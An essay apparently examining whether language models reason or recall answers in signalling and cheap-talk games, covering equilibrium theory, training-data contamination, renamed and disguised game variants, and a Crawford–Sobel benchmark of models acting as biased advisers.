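# Do language models reason in signalling games or recall them? Renamed, reframed and disguised games as tests

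## Signalling games, cheap talk and the problem of remembered answers

A signalling game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. It has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something the receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists use the model to study job applications, advertising and warranties, and biologists use it to study animal traits such as antlers.

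Researchers now put language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it) into such games, and the models often play them plausibly. But signalling games are standard classroom material, so a good score alone does not show whether a model worked out what the receiver would do with its message or reproduced an answer from its training text.

### An adviser on commission

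Suppose an insurance adviser offers a plain policy and a savings policy to a client who knows nothing about insurance. She can tell from his papers which policy suits him, but he can't. The plain policy suits two clients in three, and the adviser and client both know this. She recommends a policy and he buys one. He gains 1 if his purchase suits him and 0 if it doesn't. She earns a commission of 1 on the savings policy and nothing on the plain one, whatever his needs.

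Real advisers can behave much as these payoffs suggest. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports field experiments in which life insurance agents in India overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions.

In this example, the *state* (economists also call it the sender's type) is which policy suits the client, and the client's *prior* is his starting odds of two to one. The recommendation is the *message* and the purchase is the *action*. A *strategy* is a complete rule for choosing moves. The adviser's strategy specifies what she recommends in each state, and the client's specifies what he buys after each recommendation. A *best response* is a strategy that earns its player at least as much as any alternative, given the other player's strategy.

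The client also has to draw a conclusion from what he hears, and he does it by Bayes' rule, which Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, write out for games of this kind:

P(state | message) = P(message | state) × P(state) ÷ P(message)

Suppose the savings policy suits one third of clients, and the adviser recommends it to all of them and to half of the rest. She then recommends it rightly to one third of all clients and wrongly to another third, so a client who hears "savings" should put the chance that it is good advice at one half. He can't infer anything from the word without some belief about her strategy.

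An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other, with beliefs that fit those strategies. Honest advice and a trusting client do not form an equilibrium here, because if the client trusted the adviser, she would earn more by recommending the savings policy to everybody.

### Cheap talk and babbling

The adviser's recommendation is *cheap talk*, a message that binds no one and affects payoffs only through what the receiver does. In the oldest economic example of signalling, by contrast, a worker proves his ability by getting an education that a less able worker would find too hard, and that difficulty makes the signal believable.

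Every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the talk carries no information. Economists call this *babbling*, and *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) proves in a few lines that such an equilibrium always exists. Suppose the client sticks to his prior whatever the adviser says. He then always buys the plain policy, since it suits two clients in three. Her words don't affect his choice, so she loses nothing by saying the same thing in both states. If she does, her words carry no information and he is right to ignore them. The proof doesn't depend on her commission, so it holds even when the two players want exactly the same thing.

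With the commission, there is no equilibrium in which the adviser's recommendation changes what the client buys. She wants him to buy the savings policy in either state, so if one recommendation made that purchase likelier than the other, she would always give that one, and he could learn nothing from it. If she were instead paid 1 when he bought a policy that suited him, honest advice with a trusting client would be an equilibrium, though babbling would still be one too. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, solved the case where the sender's interest only partly matches the receiver's.

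In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) suggest that babbling is absurd where interests agree and quite reasonable where they clash. They concede that equilibrium theory gives words no fixed meaning, so a job applicant could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, as long as the employer knew the code. But people who share a language start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then assess whether to believe it, with questions such as "Why would she want me to think that?" This matters for scoring a language model because a game with shared interests has more than one equilibrium, so an experimenter who marks honesty as correct is relying on something beyond equilibrium.

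In another version of signalling games, the sender has no private fact to report and instead announces what she is about to do, as when one of two friends says which restaurant she is heading for. Farrell and Rabin discuss both kinds of talk, but for announcements they also ask whether the sender will still want to do what she said if the listener believes her.

### Three levels of play

The adviser might choose her recommendation in one of three ways. She might say what is true. She might follow her own incentive and name the product that earns her a commission. Or she might reason about the receiver, working out how this client will respond to each recommendation given what he believes about her commission, and choose the message that gets him to do what she wants.

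Whether these differ depends on the client. The table compares a trusting client, who buys the policy she recommends, with a contrary one, who suspects her and buys the other.

| Policy that suits | Client | Says what is true | Follows own incentive | Reasons about the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Trusting | "Plain" | "Savings" | "Savings" |
| Plain | Contrary | "Plain" | "Savings" | "Plain" |
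| Savings | Trusting | "Savings" | "Savings" | "Savings" |
| Savings | Contrary | "Savings" | "Savings" | "Plain" |

Each row offers only two messages, so no single row can separate all three levels. The most common test, in which a self-interested sender faces a trusting receiver, cannot distinguish plain greed from reasoning about the other player. If the receiver ignores the sender, every message is equally good for her, so her choice reveals nothing.

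The row where the plain policy suits a contrary client has a counterpart in a cheap-talk experiment. In *Deception Through Telling the Truth?!*, Sutter (2009) found a large amount of what he calls sophisticated deception, in which senders told the truth because they expected the receiver not to follow it. Their messages look the same as those of honest senders, so to tell the two apart, an experimenter has to find out what the sender expected the receiver to do.

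Receivers face the same regress as senders, and people handle it badly. In *Attempting to detect a lie*, Grabova, Nielsen and Weizsäcker (2023) gave senders an obvious reason to deceive. A sender who expects to be disbelieved deceives best by telling the truth, so a receiver who thinks the sender expects disbelief should follow the statement. Consistency requires this over a wide range of beliefs, but the receivers did the opposite. So a mismatch between a language model's stated beliefs and its choices doesn't alone show that it plays worse than a human or that it is reciting a remembered answer.

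### How the answer gets into the training data

*Contamination* is the presence in training data of a test item, a close variant of it, or its published solution. In the crudest form, the data contain the item word for word. They may instead contain a paraphrase or near-duplicate, which is the same problem with different names, a different story or reordered sentences. They may also contain the general solution, a theorem or method that solves the whole class of problems to which the item belongs.

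The general solution to signalling games is widely available. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of slides that MIT publishes openly, notes that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium and that some games have no other equilibrium, for instance when the sender always wants the receiver to take the same action. That example is the commission game without the adviser or the insurance, and its solution takes one line. In a survey of experiments on such games, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) list philosophy, linguistics, political science and theoretical biology, along with economics, as fields where the model has proved useful. If a language model was trained on a large part of the web, its training data very probably contain the result many times, in several vocabularies.

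Developers try to clean their data, usually by searching for shared strings, such as any run of 13 words that appears in both a test item and a training document, and deleting the matches. This catches copies but not paraphrases, which share few long runs of words with the original, and it cannot filter out a theorem. Nobody would want to delete the theorem anyway, because a model trained without any game theory would be a poor one to test.

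*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how many near-duplicates of test problems string matching misses. The team searched all of the post-training data of Olmo 3, a model with open training data, and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for near-duplicates of programming problems. They counted any training example that states the same task in other words, states a more general task that includes it, or supplies the key insight. This broad definition therefore includes some examples that teach part of the general solution. A second language model judged the candidate pairs, and the team checked a sample by hand. They found at least one near-duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginners' exercises. When they ran the published cleaning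 methods over the confirmed pairs, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

To test whether duplicates help, the team also trained models on some. They used 250 murder mysteries, each generated from a logical skeleton of clues, and split them into two halves of 125. For each mystery in one half, they wrote four near-duplicates that kept the reasoning and the answer. Each near-duplicate either retold the case with one or two harmless clues altered or changed all the clues about the innocent suspect. These 500 texts replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples, so each mystery had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, the rate they had estimated from the real data. On the other half, whose mysteries had no duplicates in the training data, three small models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than the same models trained without the duplicates.

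Experimenters disguise a game by keeping its structure and changing the story, and here training on such retellings raised scores on mysteries that the models had not met in that training. The paper calls this *shallow generalization*, meaning a gain that spreads across one benchmark but not to related ones. The evidence that the gain stops there is weak, as the paper acknowledges, because the comparison test was so hard that Olmo 3 scored near chance on it anyway. On the programming exercises, training on near-duplicates did raise scores on a related benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Four duplicates per 10,000 training examples is a realistic rate for one mystery, but all 125 were duplicated at once, so one training example in twenty was a murder mystery of the same kind. That larger figure is probably the one that matters for the unseen half. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the uncontaminated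 model got worse during training. The mechanism and the failure of the filters carry over to signalling games, but the size of the effect may well not, since none of the tasks was a game and the trained models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters).

An easier check, which doesn't require access to the training data, is to reword the questions and see whether scores fall. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this with 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. Average accuracy over six models fell by 5 points on paraphrases and by 7 when the wording referred to things indirectly. This is weak evidence of recall, because the results varied between models and some may be unreliable. GPT-4o gained 9 points from paraphrasing. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, which is close to guessing among four options,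 and a fault in extracting its answers seems a likelier cause than ignorance. Indirect wording may also just be harder to understand, even for a reader who doesn't remember the original.

### What a right answer can prove

Suppose a model plays the commission game as receiver and ignores the adviser. Call that answer *a*. There are two explanations: the model recalled that talk is worthless in this game, or it derived as much from the payoffs. Bayes' rule gives the weight of the evidence:

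odds of recall after seeing *a* = odds of recall before × P(*a* | recall) ÷ P(*a* | reasoning)

On the textbook version of the game, reasoning and recall both make *a* nearly certain. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore close to 1, and observing *a* barely changes the odds between the explanations. More runs or a higher score don't help, because each further right answer again multiplies the odds by about 1.

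To tell reasoning from recall, a test needs a version of the game on which the two explanations predict different answers. One way is to change the payoffs so that the best choice is now *b*, while the description still looks like the familiar game. If a reasoning model would answer *b* nine times in ten and a reciting model one time in ten, a single *b* multiplies the odds in favour of reasoning by nine. Another way is to keep the payoffs but disguise the game. A model that depends on recognising the game should then do worse, while one that works from the payoffs should do as well as before.

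A small change to a game can change its solution. Farrell and Rabin give two versions of a hiring game that differ only in the applicant's payoff when she has low ability and gets the demanding job. If that payoff is 0, she has no reason to lie about her ability, but if it is 2, her claims tell the employer nothing. Both versions have been in print with their solutions since 1996, so a model could recall either answer. An altered game can distinguish reasoning from recall only if the altered version isn't itself a textbook case.

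Wrong answers need the same care, because a model that fails on the altered game may have misread a table or made an arithmetic mistake. It is stronger evidence of recall if the model confidently gives the original game's answer where it is no longer the best choice. Errors scattered over all the options suggest that the game was hard for the model.

A model can also combine recall with reasoning. An economist who meets the commission game does not derive the babbling result afresh. She remembers that talk is worthless when the sender always wants the same action, checks that this sender does, and answers. This is competent, even though most of it is memory. For large games there may be no practical alternative to recall. Babichenko and colleagues proved that even approximating the sender's best cheap-talk equilibrium is computationally intractable (NP-hard) in general, though it is easy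 when the receiver has only two actions. Unlike someone who merely repeats the theorem, the economist checks that its condition holds in this game. A model that does the same will change its answer when the adviser's pay changes, however much of the theory it has memorized.

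## A two-state game rewritten four ways

A made-up coin game is small enough to solve completely and shows what a test of reasoning about the receiver has to contain. A fair coin lands heads or tails. The sender sees it and says "heads" or "tails". The receiver, who hasn't seen the coin, guesses how it landed and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. An *aligned* sender also earns 1 when the guess is correct. An *opposed* sender earns 1 when it is wrong. The figures given for this game are calculations, not experimental results.

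### The best message depends on the receiver

Suppose the receiver believes the message and guesses the side the sender named with probability q, and otherwise guesses the other side. An opposed sender who lies earns q on average, because he is wrong exactly when he believes her. If she tells the truth, she earns 1 − q, because he is wrong only when he disbelieves her. She should therefore lie when q is above one half and tell the truth when it is below. An aligned sender instead earns q by telling the truth and 1 − q by lying.

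*When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) already contains the solution to the opposed version, a coin-toss game between senders who want to mislead and receivers who want the truth. A sender gains b if she succeeds and loses c if she fails, so the advantage of lying over telling the truth is (b + c)(2q − 1), where q is the share of receivers who believe. Higher stakes make the choice matter more, but lying is still better only when more than half of receivers believe. In the only equilibrium, senders lie half the time and receivers believe half the time, so the messages carry no information.

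A receiver who plays his equilibrium strategy can't be used to test a sender, because he believes her half the time (q = 1/2) and she earns one half on average whatever she says. A test needs a receiver whose q is far from one half. The table gives the best message against the two extremes, a *believing* receiver (q = 1) and an *inverting* one (q = 0).

| Sender | Believing receiver | Inverting receiver |
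|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Truth | Lie |
| Opposed | Lie | Truth |

Giving a friend directions belongs in the top left cell. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) gives an example for each cell in the bottom row, though in both the sender signals what he plans to do. Before D-Day, the Allies set up a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest a landing at Calais. The Germans believed it and overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford admits that the real history was much more complex. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming waits in ambush on one of two escape routes and lights campfires there. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that route and is ambushed.

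The top right cell is the strangest because a friendly sender lies for the listener's own good. Farrell and Rabin give an example in a footnote. The Greek word for "yes" is "ne" and the word for "no" sounds a little like "okay", so an American visitor may mistake each for the other. A helpful Greek who noticed this might do best to answer with the wrong word.

A sender who always tells the truth is right in two of the four cells, top left and bottom right. A sender who lies whenever interests conflict is also right in two, both in the left-hand column. No rule based only on the sender's own incentive can do better, because it gives the same answer for both cells in a row, and those cells call for opposite messages. Randomising doesn't help, because it lowers the chance of being right in one cell of a row by as much as it raises it in the other. A rule based only on the receiver's likely response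 has the same limit, because the two cells in each column also call for opposite messages. To be right in all four cells, a sender has to combine her own incentive with the receiver's likely response.

As in the commission game, an experiment that uses only a trusting receiver can't distinguish plain self-interest from reasoning about the other player, even if it also flips the sender's incentive. It still covers only the left-hand column, where a sender who lies whenever interests conflict gets a perfect score. Adding an inverting receiver lowers that sender's score to one half, the score expected from guessing. Each cell also needs trials with both heads and tails, because otherwise a model that says "heads" out of habit could look honest or dishonest depending on how the coin fell.

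### Predicting whether the receiver will believe

The sender needs only arithmetic if the experimenter states q. Having to work out q from what the receiver knows about her makes the task harder and closer to real communication.

Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, models such predictions with *level-k* thinking, in which people start from a naive picture of the other player and improve on it in a small number of steps (k), each a best response to the one before. In games without messages, the naive picture is usually a player who chooses at random. For games with messages, Crawford argues that people first try to understand a message's literal meaning, even when it comes from an enemy, and only then consider the enemy's motives. The naive sender therefore tells the truth, and the naive receiver believes what the sender says.

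In the opposed coin game, the steps of reasoning run in a circle, from the sender lying, to the receiver inverting the message, to the sender telling the truth, to the receiver believing it, and back to the sender lying. Two equally selfish senders can therefore send opposite messages because one has thought a step further. Crawford accordingly puts Kongming one level above Cao Cao.

In the aligned game, further steps of reasoning don't change either player's strategy, because truth is the best message to a receiver who believes it and belief is the best response to a truthful sender. An aligned sender should therefore never meet a receiver who inverts her message unless something has gone wrong, such as a language mix-up or a false belief about her payoff. An experimenter can set up the false belief by telling the sender that she earns 1 if the receiver guesses correctly, but that the receiver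 thinks she earns 1 if the guess is wrong. The sender then has to consider what the receiver believes about her incentives, which is second-order reasoning, and the rule "lie when interests conflict" doesn't help her.

Even in this design, the right answer depends on how the receiver interprets the message. A receiver who thinks the sender's interests oppose his may assume the opposite of what she says, or he may expect her to foresee this and believe her. Experimenters therefore need either to state how the receiver behaves or to ask the sender what she expects. In Crawford's 2003 model, some players are sophisticated enough to know how common each kind of thinker is. If sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender chooses the message that fools the most common kind of receiver. If they are common, the outcome is the same as it would be without messages.

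### The four versions

In the *canonical* version, the one closest to published descriptions, the description of the game given to a language model playing the sender might read as follows.

> A fair coin lands heads or tails. Only you see the result. You say "heads" or "tails", and the receiver then guesses how the coin landed. The receiver earns 1 point if the guess is correct, and you earn 1 point if it is wrong. Eight times in ten, this receiver guesses the side the sender named.

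The model should lie, because lying earns 0.8 on average and telling the truth earns 0.2. If it recalled the published equilibrium and lied half the time, it would earn 0.5.

The *renamed* version keeps the sentence structure but changes the words. The coin becomes a device that shows "mip" or "dax", the receiver becomes Player 2, and the sender says "mip" or "dax". The payoffs and the eight-in-ten figure stay the same, so the model should still lie.

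The third version hides the game in a *story* that contains no sender, receiver or points for guessing.

> An owl is roosting in either the north wood or the south wood, and each is equally likely. Ines saw it this morning and Omar has not. Omar asks which wood it is in. She names one, and he has time to search only one. If he finds the owl, he gains a point in the bird club's contest. If he misses it, Ines gains a point. Omar follows a tip like hers eight times in ten.

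Ines gains most by naming the wrong wood. A job interview story would disguise the game less well, because Farrell and Rabin already mention one with the same conflict. In theirs, able applicants want to loaf in the easy job while less able ones want the demanding job's salary, so the applicant always prefers the assignment the employer would regret.

The *payoff-altered* version changes one word of the canonical text, so that the sender earns 1 point if the guess is "correct". This is an *incentive flip*, which turns an opposed sender into an aligned one or the reverse. Telling the truth now earns 0.8, so a model that recognises the coin game and repeats the answer it has seen before will lie and earn only 0.2.

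A story is a useful disguise only if the model doesn't recognise the game behind it. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) reports a test of this with tic-tac-toe, a game without messages. One disguise was a game with the numbers 1 to 9. These fit into a three-by-three grid in which every row, column and diagonal sums to 15, so three numbers with that sum correspond to three in a row. The models played about as well under the disguises as in ordinary tic-tac-toe, and in their written reasoning they often identified the hidden game from the rules alone. If a model also recognises the game behind the owl story, similar play in the two versions is no evidence against recall.

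Experimenters can check for this with a *recognition probe*, in which they ask the model to name the game from its description. They must run the probe outside the game session, or it may prompt the memory it is meant to detect. A positive result doesn't prove that the model recited a solution, since it may name the game and still work through the payoffs. A negative result is more useful, because the model's choice is then less likely to have come from a remembered solution.

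### When two descriptions are the same game

The claim that the owl story is the coin game in disguise needs a definition behind it. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, give one for games in which two players choose actions and nobody has private information. A new description is *payoff-equivalent* to the old one if there are one-to-one maps, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, that pair each player's old actions with new ones so that every payoff stays the same:

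u′ᵢ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the two players' actions, and uᵢ and u′ᵢ are player i's payoffs in the old and new descriptions. The equation must hold for both players and every pair of actions.

A signalling game also has states and messages, so the definition needs extending. Let σ map the old states to the new ones, μ the old messages to the new ones, and α the receiver's old actions to his new ones. If p(s) is the prior probability of state s, a *payoff-equivalent rewriting* satisfies two conditions:

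p′(σ(s)) = p(s)

u′ᵢ(σ(s), μ(m), α(a)) = uᵢ(s, m, a)

for both players and every combination of state s, message m and action a. The order of moves and each player's information must also stay the same. If the description says how the receiver behaves, as with the eight in ten, that behaviour has to go through the same maps.

The owl story passes. Heads becomes the north wood and tails the south wood, the message "heads" becomes the answer "north", and a guess of heads becomes a search of the north wood. Ines gains a point in exactly the cases where the opposed sender does.

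The payoff-altered version fails under every choice of maps, because renaming can rearrange the outcomes but can't change how many players earn a point in each one. Exactly one player earns a point in every round of the opposed game, while in the aligned game either both do or neither does.

The definition also covers some changes that seem to alter the payoffs but only rename the guesses. Suppose an experimenter changes the aligned game to pay both players for a *wrong* guess. Swapping the names of the receiver's two guesses, so that "heads" now stands for tails, makes every payoff match the aligned game again. A player who follows the payoffs is solving the same problem, but a model that has learned to treat wrong guesses as bad may make mistakes.

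### What renaming does to a message

Because a cheap-talk message doesn't enter the payoffs, the second condition doesn't restrict μ. In the coin game, σ and α have to match because a guess is correct only if it fits the state, but the messages can map to anything. "Heads" can stay "heads" or become "triangle" or "tails". By the definition, all of these are the same game, although the last turns every honest report into a lie.

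Equilibrium theory allows this, just as it allows "swordfish" to mean high ability, but players who share a language start from a message's ordinary meaning and only have to judge whether to believe it. In the aligned coin game, the message "heads" is what Farrell and Rabin call *self-signalling*, because the sender wants the receiver to think the coin shows heads if and only if it does. An opposed sender wants the receiver to think the coin shows heads only when it shows tails, so the receiver has a reason to doubt her.

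This relies on the *rich-language assumption*, under which cheap talk can fail because the listener doesn't believe it, but not because the listener doesn't understand it. In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Farrell uses the assumption to define a stricter kind of equilibrium that rules out some implausible solutions. He limits it to players who already share a language, so that even an unexpected message has a clear literal meaning. Players given a made-up vocabulary may not share such a language.

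Whether the sender can lie in a renamed game depends on how the experimenter chooses the new names. If the state is "mip" and the sender can say "mip", the shared name tells both players what the message means, so the sender can still lie. Crawford makes this point about an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which states and messages were both numbers from 1 to 5, writing that the match between the labels "makes lying meaningful". If the states are "mip" and "dax" but the sender can say only "triangle" or "square", the names don't link any message to a state, so the sender can neither tell the truth nor lie.

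Aligned players who share a language should earn 1 each in every round. If the messages are triangles and squares and there is only one round, they can't know which message goes with which state, so the receiver guesses right half the time and their average falls to one half, even if both reason correctly. The opposed sender could expect 0.8 from lying to the receiver who believes her eight times in ten, but "triangle" has no agreed meaning for him to believe, so she too can expect only one half. Level-k reasoning doesn't help either, because if no message counts as truthful, the naive sender can only choose at random, and every message is then equally good at every later step. So a model that lies in the coin game and picks at random between triangle and square may have reasoned correctly both times.

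Players can develop their own code if they play long enough. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) explains that with two states and two messages, there are two perfect codes, and neither is better than the other. In its learning model, the sender has an urn for each state, containing balls that represent messages, and the receiver has an urn for each message, containing balls that represent actions. The players draw from the urns and adjust their contents by reinforcement learning, so successful choices become more likely. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes a version with language models. The sender sees four objects, one of them the target, and sends a short string of symbols with no assigned meaning. The receiver sees the same objects and the string, then picks an object. They play 200 rounds and learn the right answer after each. The players get no help from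 familiar words, but the game tests whether they can cooperate to settle on a code, which is a different skill from predicting how a suspicious listener will take a plain statement.

Language models may treat messages as if they meant something even when they share no code. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), models could send each other only numbers before choosing an action in a two-player game. They mostly sent payoff values that stood out in that game, and the numbers did not encode the action the sender was about to choose. The receiving models still based their own messages on the structure of the ones they received. An experimenter who checked only whether receivers respond to messages could mistake this for communication.

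Two ways of renaming messages preserve the right answer. The first keeps the labels of states and messages matched, as with "mip". The second states how the receiver responds, for instance that he picks mip after "triangle" eight times in ten. The payoffs then determine the best message, and a model that chooses the other one has made a mistake. But the model no longer has to work out what the receiver believes, so matched labels are better for testing second-order reasoning.

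### Steady play and responsive play

A natural test of a model is whether it plays the same way in the first three versions, because they are the same game. The next table compares the messages of three simple senders with the best messages for a receiver who believes the message eight times in ten and for one who inverts it eight times in ten.

| | Canonical | Renamed | Story | Payoff-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
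| Always truthful | Truth | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Lies when interests conflict | Lie | Lie | Lie | Truth |
| Repeats the known answer to a game it recognises | Lie | Unclear | Unclear | Lie |
| *Best against a mostly believing receiver* | Lie | Lie | Lie | Truth |
| *Best against a mostly inverting receiver* | Truth | Truth | Truth | Lie |

The truthful sender is invariant, since no rewriting changes what she does. She could do this without reading the payoffs, and against a believing receiver she is wrong in all three equivalent versions. Invariance therefore doesn't show reasoning unless the sender also changes her message when the payoffs call for it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also be invariant on their measure because it ignores the game entirely.

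A sender can also respond to the payoffs without thinking the game through. One who lies whenever interests conflict gets every version right, including the altered one, if the receiver believes her, but gets every version wrong if the receiver takes each message to mean its opposite. A test that used all four versions but only a believing receiver would therefore score her as highly as a sender who had thought the game through.

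Rates that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues took from an earlier study by Lorè and Heydari show how much steadiness and responsiveness can differ. The rates are approximate because the team read them off published charts, and each represents 300 runs. The games had no messages, and the models are old. Two of the games were the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting pays more whatever the other player does, and Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating does. One story presented both games as a business meeting, and another presented them as a talk between friends looking for a compromise.

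| Model | Story | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in Prisoner's Delight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Business | 9% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | Friends | 32% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | Business | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | Friends | 99% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 changed less between the stories and scores higher on the team's robustness measure. But it hardly responded to the payoffs, and under the business story it refused to cooperate four times in five in a game where cooperating was always better. GPT-4 followed the payoffs exactly in the business story but ignored them in the friendly one. It could evidently tell the two games apart, but an experimenter who used only the friendly story would have concluded that it couldn't. A test should therefore alter the payoffs in both the canonical version and the story. In the altered story, Ines gains her point when Omar finds the owl.

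Invariance is just as hard to interpret when the players do send messages. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had models draw a number from 1 to 6 and claim that number or a higher one, which the opponent could challenge. Players lost points for caught bluffs, so this is a signalling game but not cheap talk. When the researchers reworded the prompt, Claude Haiku kept bluffing at a rate near 0.59, while GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 0.08 to about 0.66. Haiku may have been steady because it attended to the payoffs, but a fixed habit of bluffing would produce the same result. Habit is a plausible explanation because, across the models, a fitted tendency to bluff predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium tested.

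No published study appears to have tested a signalling game in all four versions. The closest is *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), which runs a similar set of versions and adds a recognition probe, but none of its games has an informed sender advising a receiver. Other papers cover parts of the design. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports tests with swapped action labels and a business story with unchanged payoffs, but in repeated games without an informed sender. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) has a cheap-talk sender and varies how far the sender's interests diverge from the receiver's. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) covers small payoff changes in games where players announce an action before playing.

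## An adviser with a known bias: the Crawford–Sobel benchmark

The adviser on commission wants the same purchase whatever the client needs, so her recommendation gives him no information. If she instead wants him to buy a little more cover than suits him, her preference depends on his needs, and her advice can convey some of what she knows, but not all of it. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much she can convey. *Truthful AI Advisors* uses their solution as a benchmark for language models, and two of its follow-up tests directly address whether a model computes an answer or recalls it.

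### Intervals that grow by 4b

In the standard example, the state ω can be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver chooses an action a from 0 to 1. For the insurance client, ω is the amount of cover that suits him and a is the amount he buys. The payoffs are

receiver: −(a − ω)²

sender: −(a − ω − b)²

The receiver does best when a equals ω, and the sender does best when a equals ω + b. Both players know b, the sender's *bias*.

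The receiver can't take exact amounts at face value, because a sender with a bias of 0.04 who saw 0.50 would say 0.54 if he believed her. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender in effect divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one contains ω. These vaguer reports can be credible because she can't move him up by just 0.04, and naming another interval would move him further than she wants.

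A receiver who hears an interval chooses its midpoint, since every value in it is equally likely. The boundaries then follow from one condition, that a sender whose state lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two intervals that meet there. Let the lower interval have length ℓ and the upper one length ℓ′. Her ideal action is b above the boundary, so the lower midpoint is ℓ/2 + b below her ideal and the upper midpoint is ℓ′/2 − b above it. She is indifferent when these distances are equal:

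ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, so ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. Advice is precise at the bottom of the scale because a sender with an upward bias has little reason to understate the amount.

If there are N intervals, their lengths must add up to 1, which fixes the first length:

ℓ₁ = [1 − 2bN(N − 1)] ÷ N

This length has to be positive, so N can't be too large. The maximum is

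N(b) = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

For b = 0.04, the square root of 51 is about 7.14. Half of that, less one half, is 3.07, which rounds up to a maximum of 4 intervals. The first length is (1 − 0.96) ÷ 4 = 0.01, and each later interval is 0.16 longer, so the four lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries lie at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the receiver's four actions are 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 and 0.755. A sender who sees 0.18 wants an action of 0.22, which is halfway between 0.095 and 0.345, and so is indifferent between those two actions. An equilibrium with five intervals is impossible because the first length would be −0.12.

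Coarser equilibria with three intervals, two, or one (babbling) also exist at this bias. Before the sender learns the state, both players prefer the equilibrium with the finest partition. No equilibrium conveys more information, so this one is also the natural benchmark for over-revelation.

### Eight models in the sender's seat

*Truthful AI Advisors* preregistered a design with four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. None of these is a *reasoning model*, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, so the study later added four that are: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Including follow-up tests, it collected 39,569 messages. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. At zero the sender can reveal everything in equilibrium, and at the other four values the finest partition has seven, four, three and two intervals,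 respectively. For each bias and prompt, every model received the same 200 states, written to six decimal places, and sent one message about each.

The team used three prompts. In the neutral one, they gave the model the state, the bias and both payoff formulas, and asked for one short message. In another, they told the model to maximise its own payoff. In the third, they called the model an adviser and said that accurate and honest communication was important. All three prompts use the theory's symbols, ω, a and b, and present the game undisguised, whereas other experimenters have put a biased adviser in a story about a restaurant.

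To measure how much the messages revealed, the team fitted a *decoder*, a program that estimates from a model's messages in one condition which action a well-informed receiver would take after each. They then sorted the states and the actions into 20 equal bins and computed the mutual information between them:

I = Σ p(r, c) log [p(r, c) ÷ (p(r) p(c))]

Here p(r, c) is the share of rounds in which the state falls in bin r and the action in bin c. The score is I divided by the uncertainty about the state's bin before any message, so it runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The finest equilibrium scores 0.53, 0.33, 0.22 and 0.18 at the four positive biases. A model over-reveals on this measure if it scores more than 0.05 above the equilibrium value.

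The models scored between 0.82 and 0.96. An earlier version of the paper, with only the first four models, gave a range of 0.78 to 0.94. The models announced the state plus their bias rather than an interval, so a model given a state of 0.50 and a bias of 0.04 would announce 0.54. With no bias, they announced the state itself. Llama-3.3-70B broke the format rules so often that the paper reports it as a failure rather than as a data point.

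Information fell as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but it stayed far above the equilibrium level. Some of the fall may be mechanical, because a sender who keeps her number at or below 1 has to give the same report for every state within b of the top, and that range widens with the bias.

Telling a model to maximise its payoff instead of telling it to be honest made almost no difference to how much information its messages carried. But honesty and constant exaggeration score the same on this measure, because a receiver who knows the model's habit can recover the state from "0.54" as easily as from "0.50".

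When a model reports ω + b, we also cannot tell whether it simply named the action it wanted or expected the receiver to believe the number. The coin game has the same ambiguity between greed and reasoning.

### People exaggerate too

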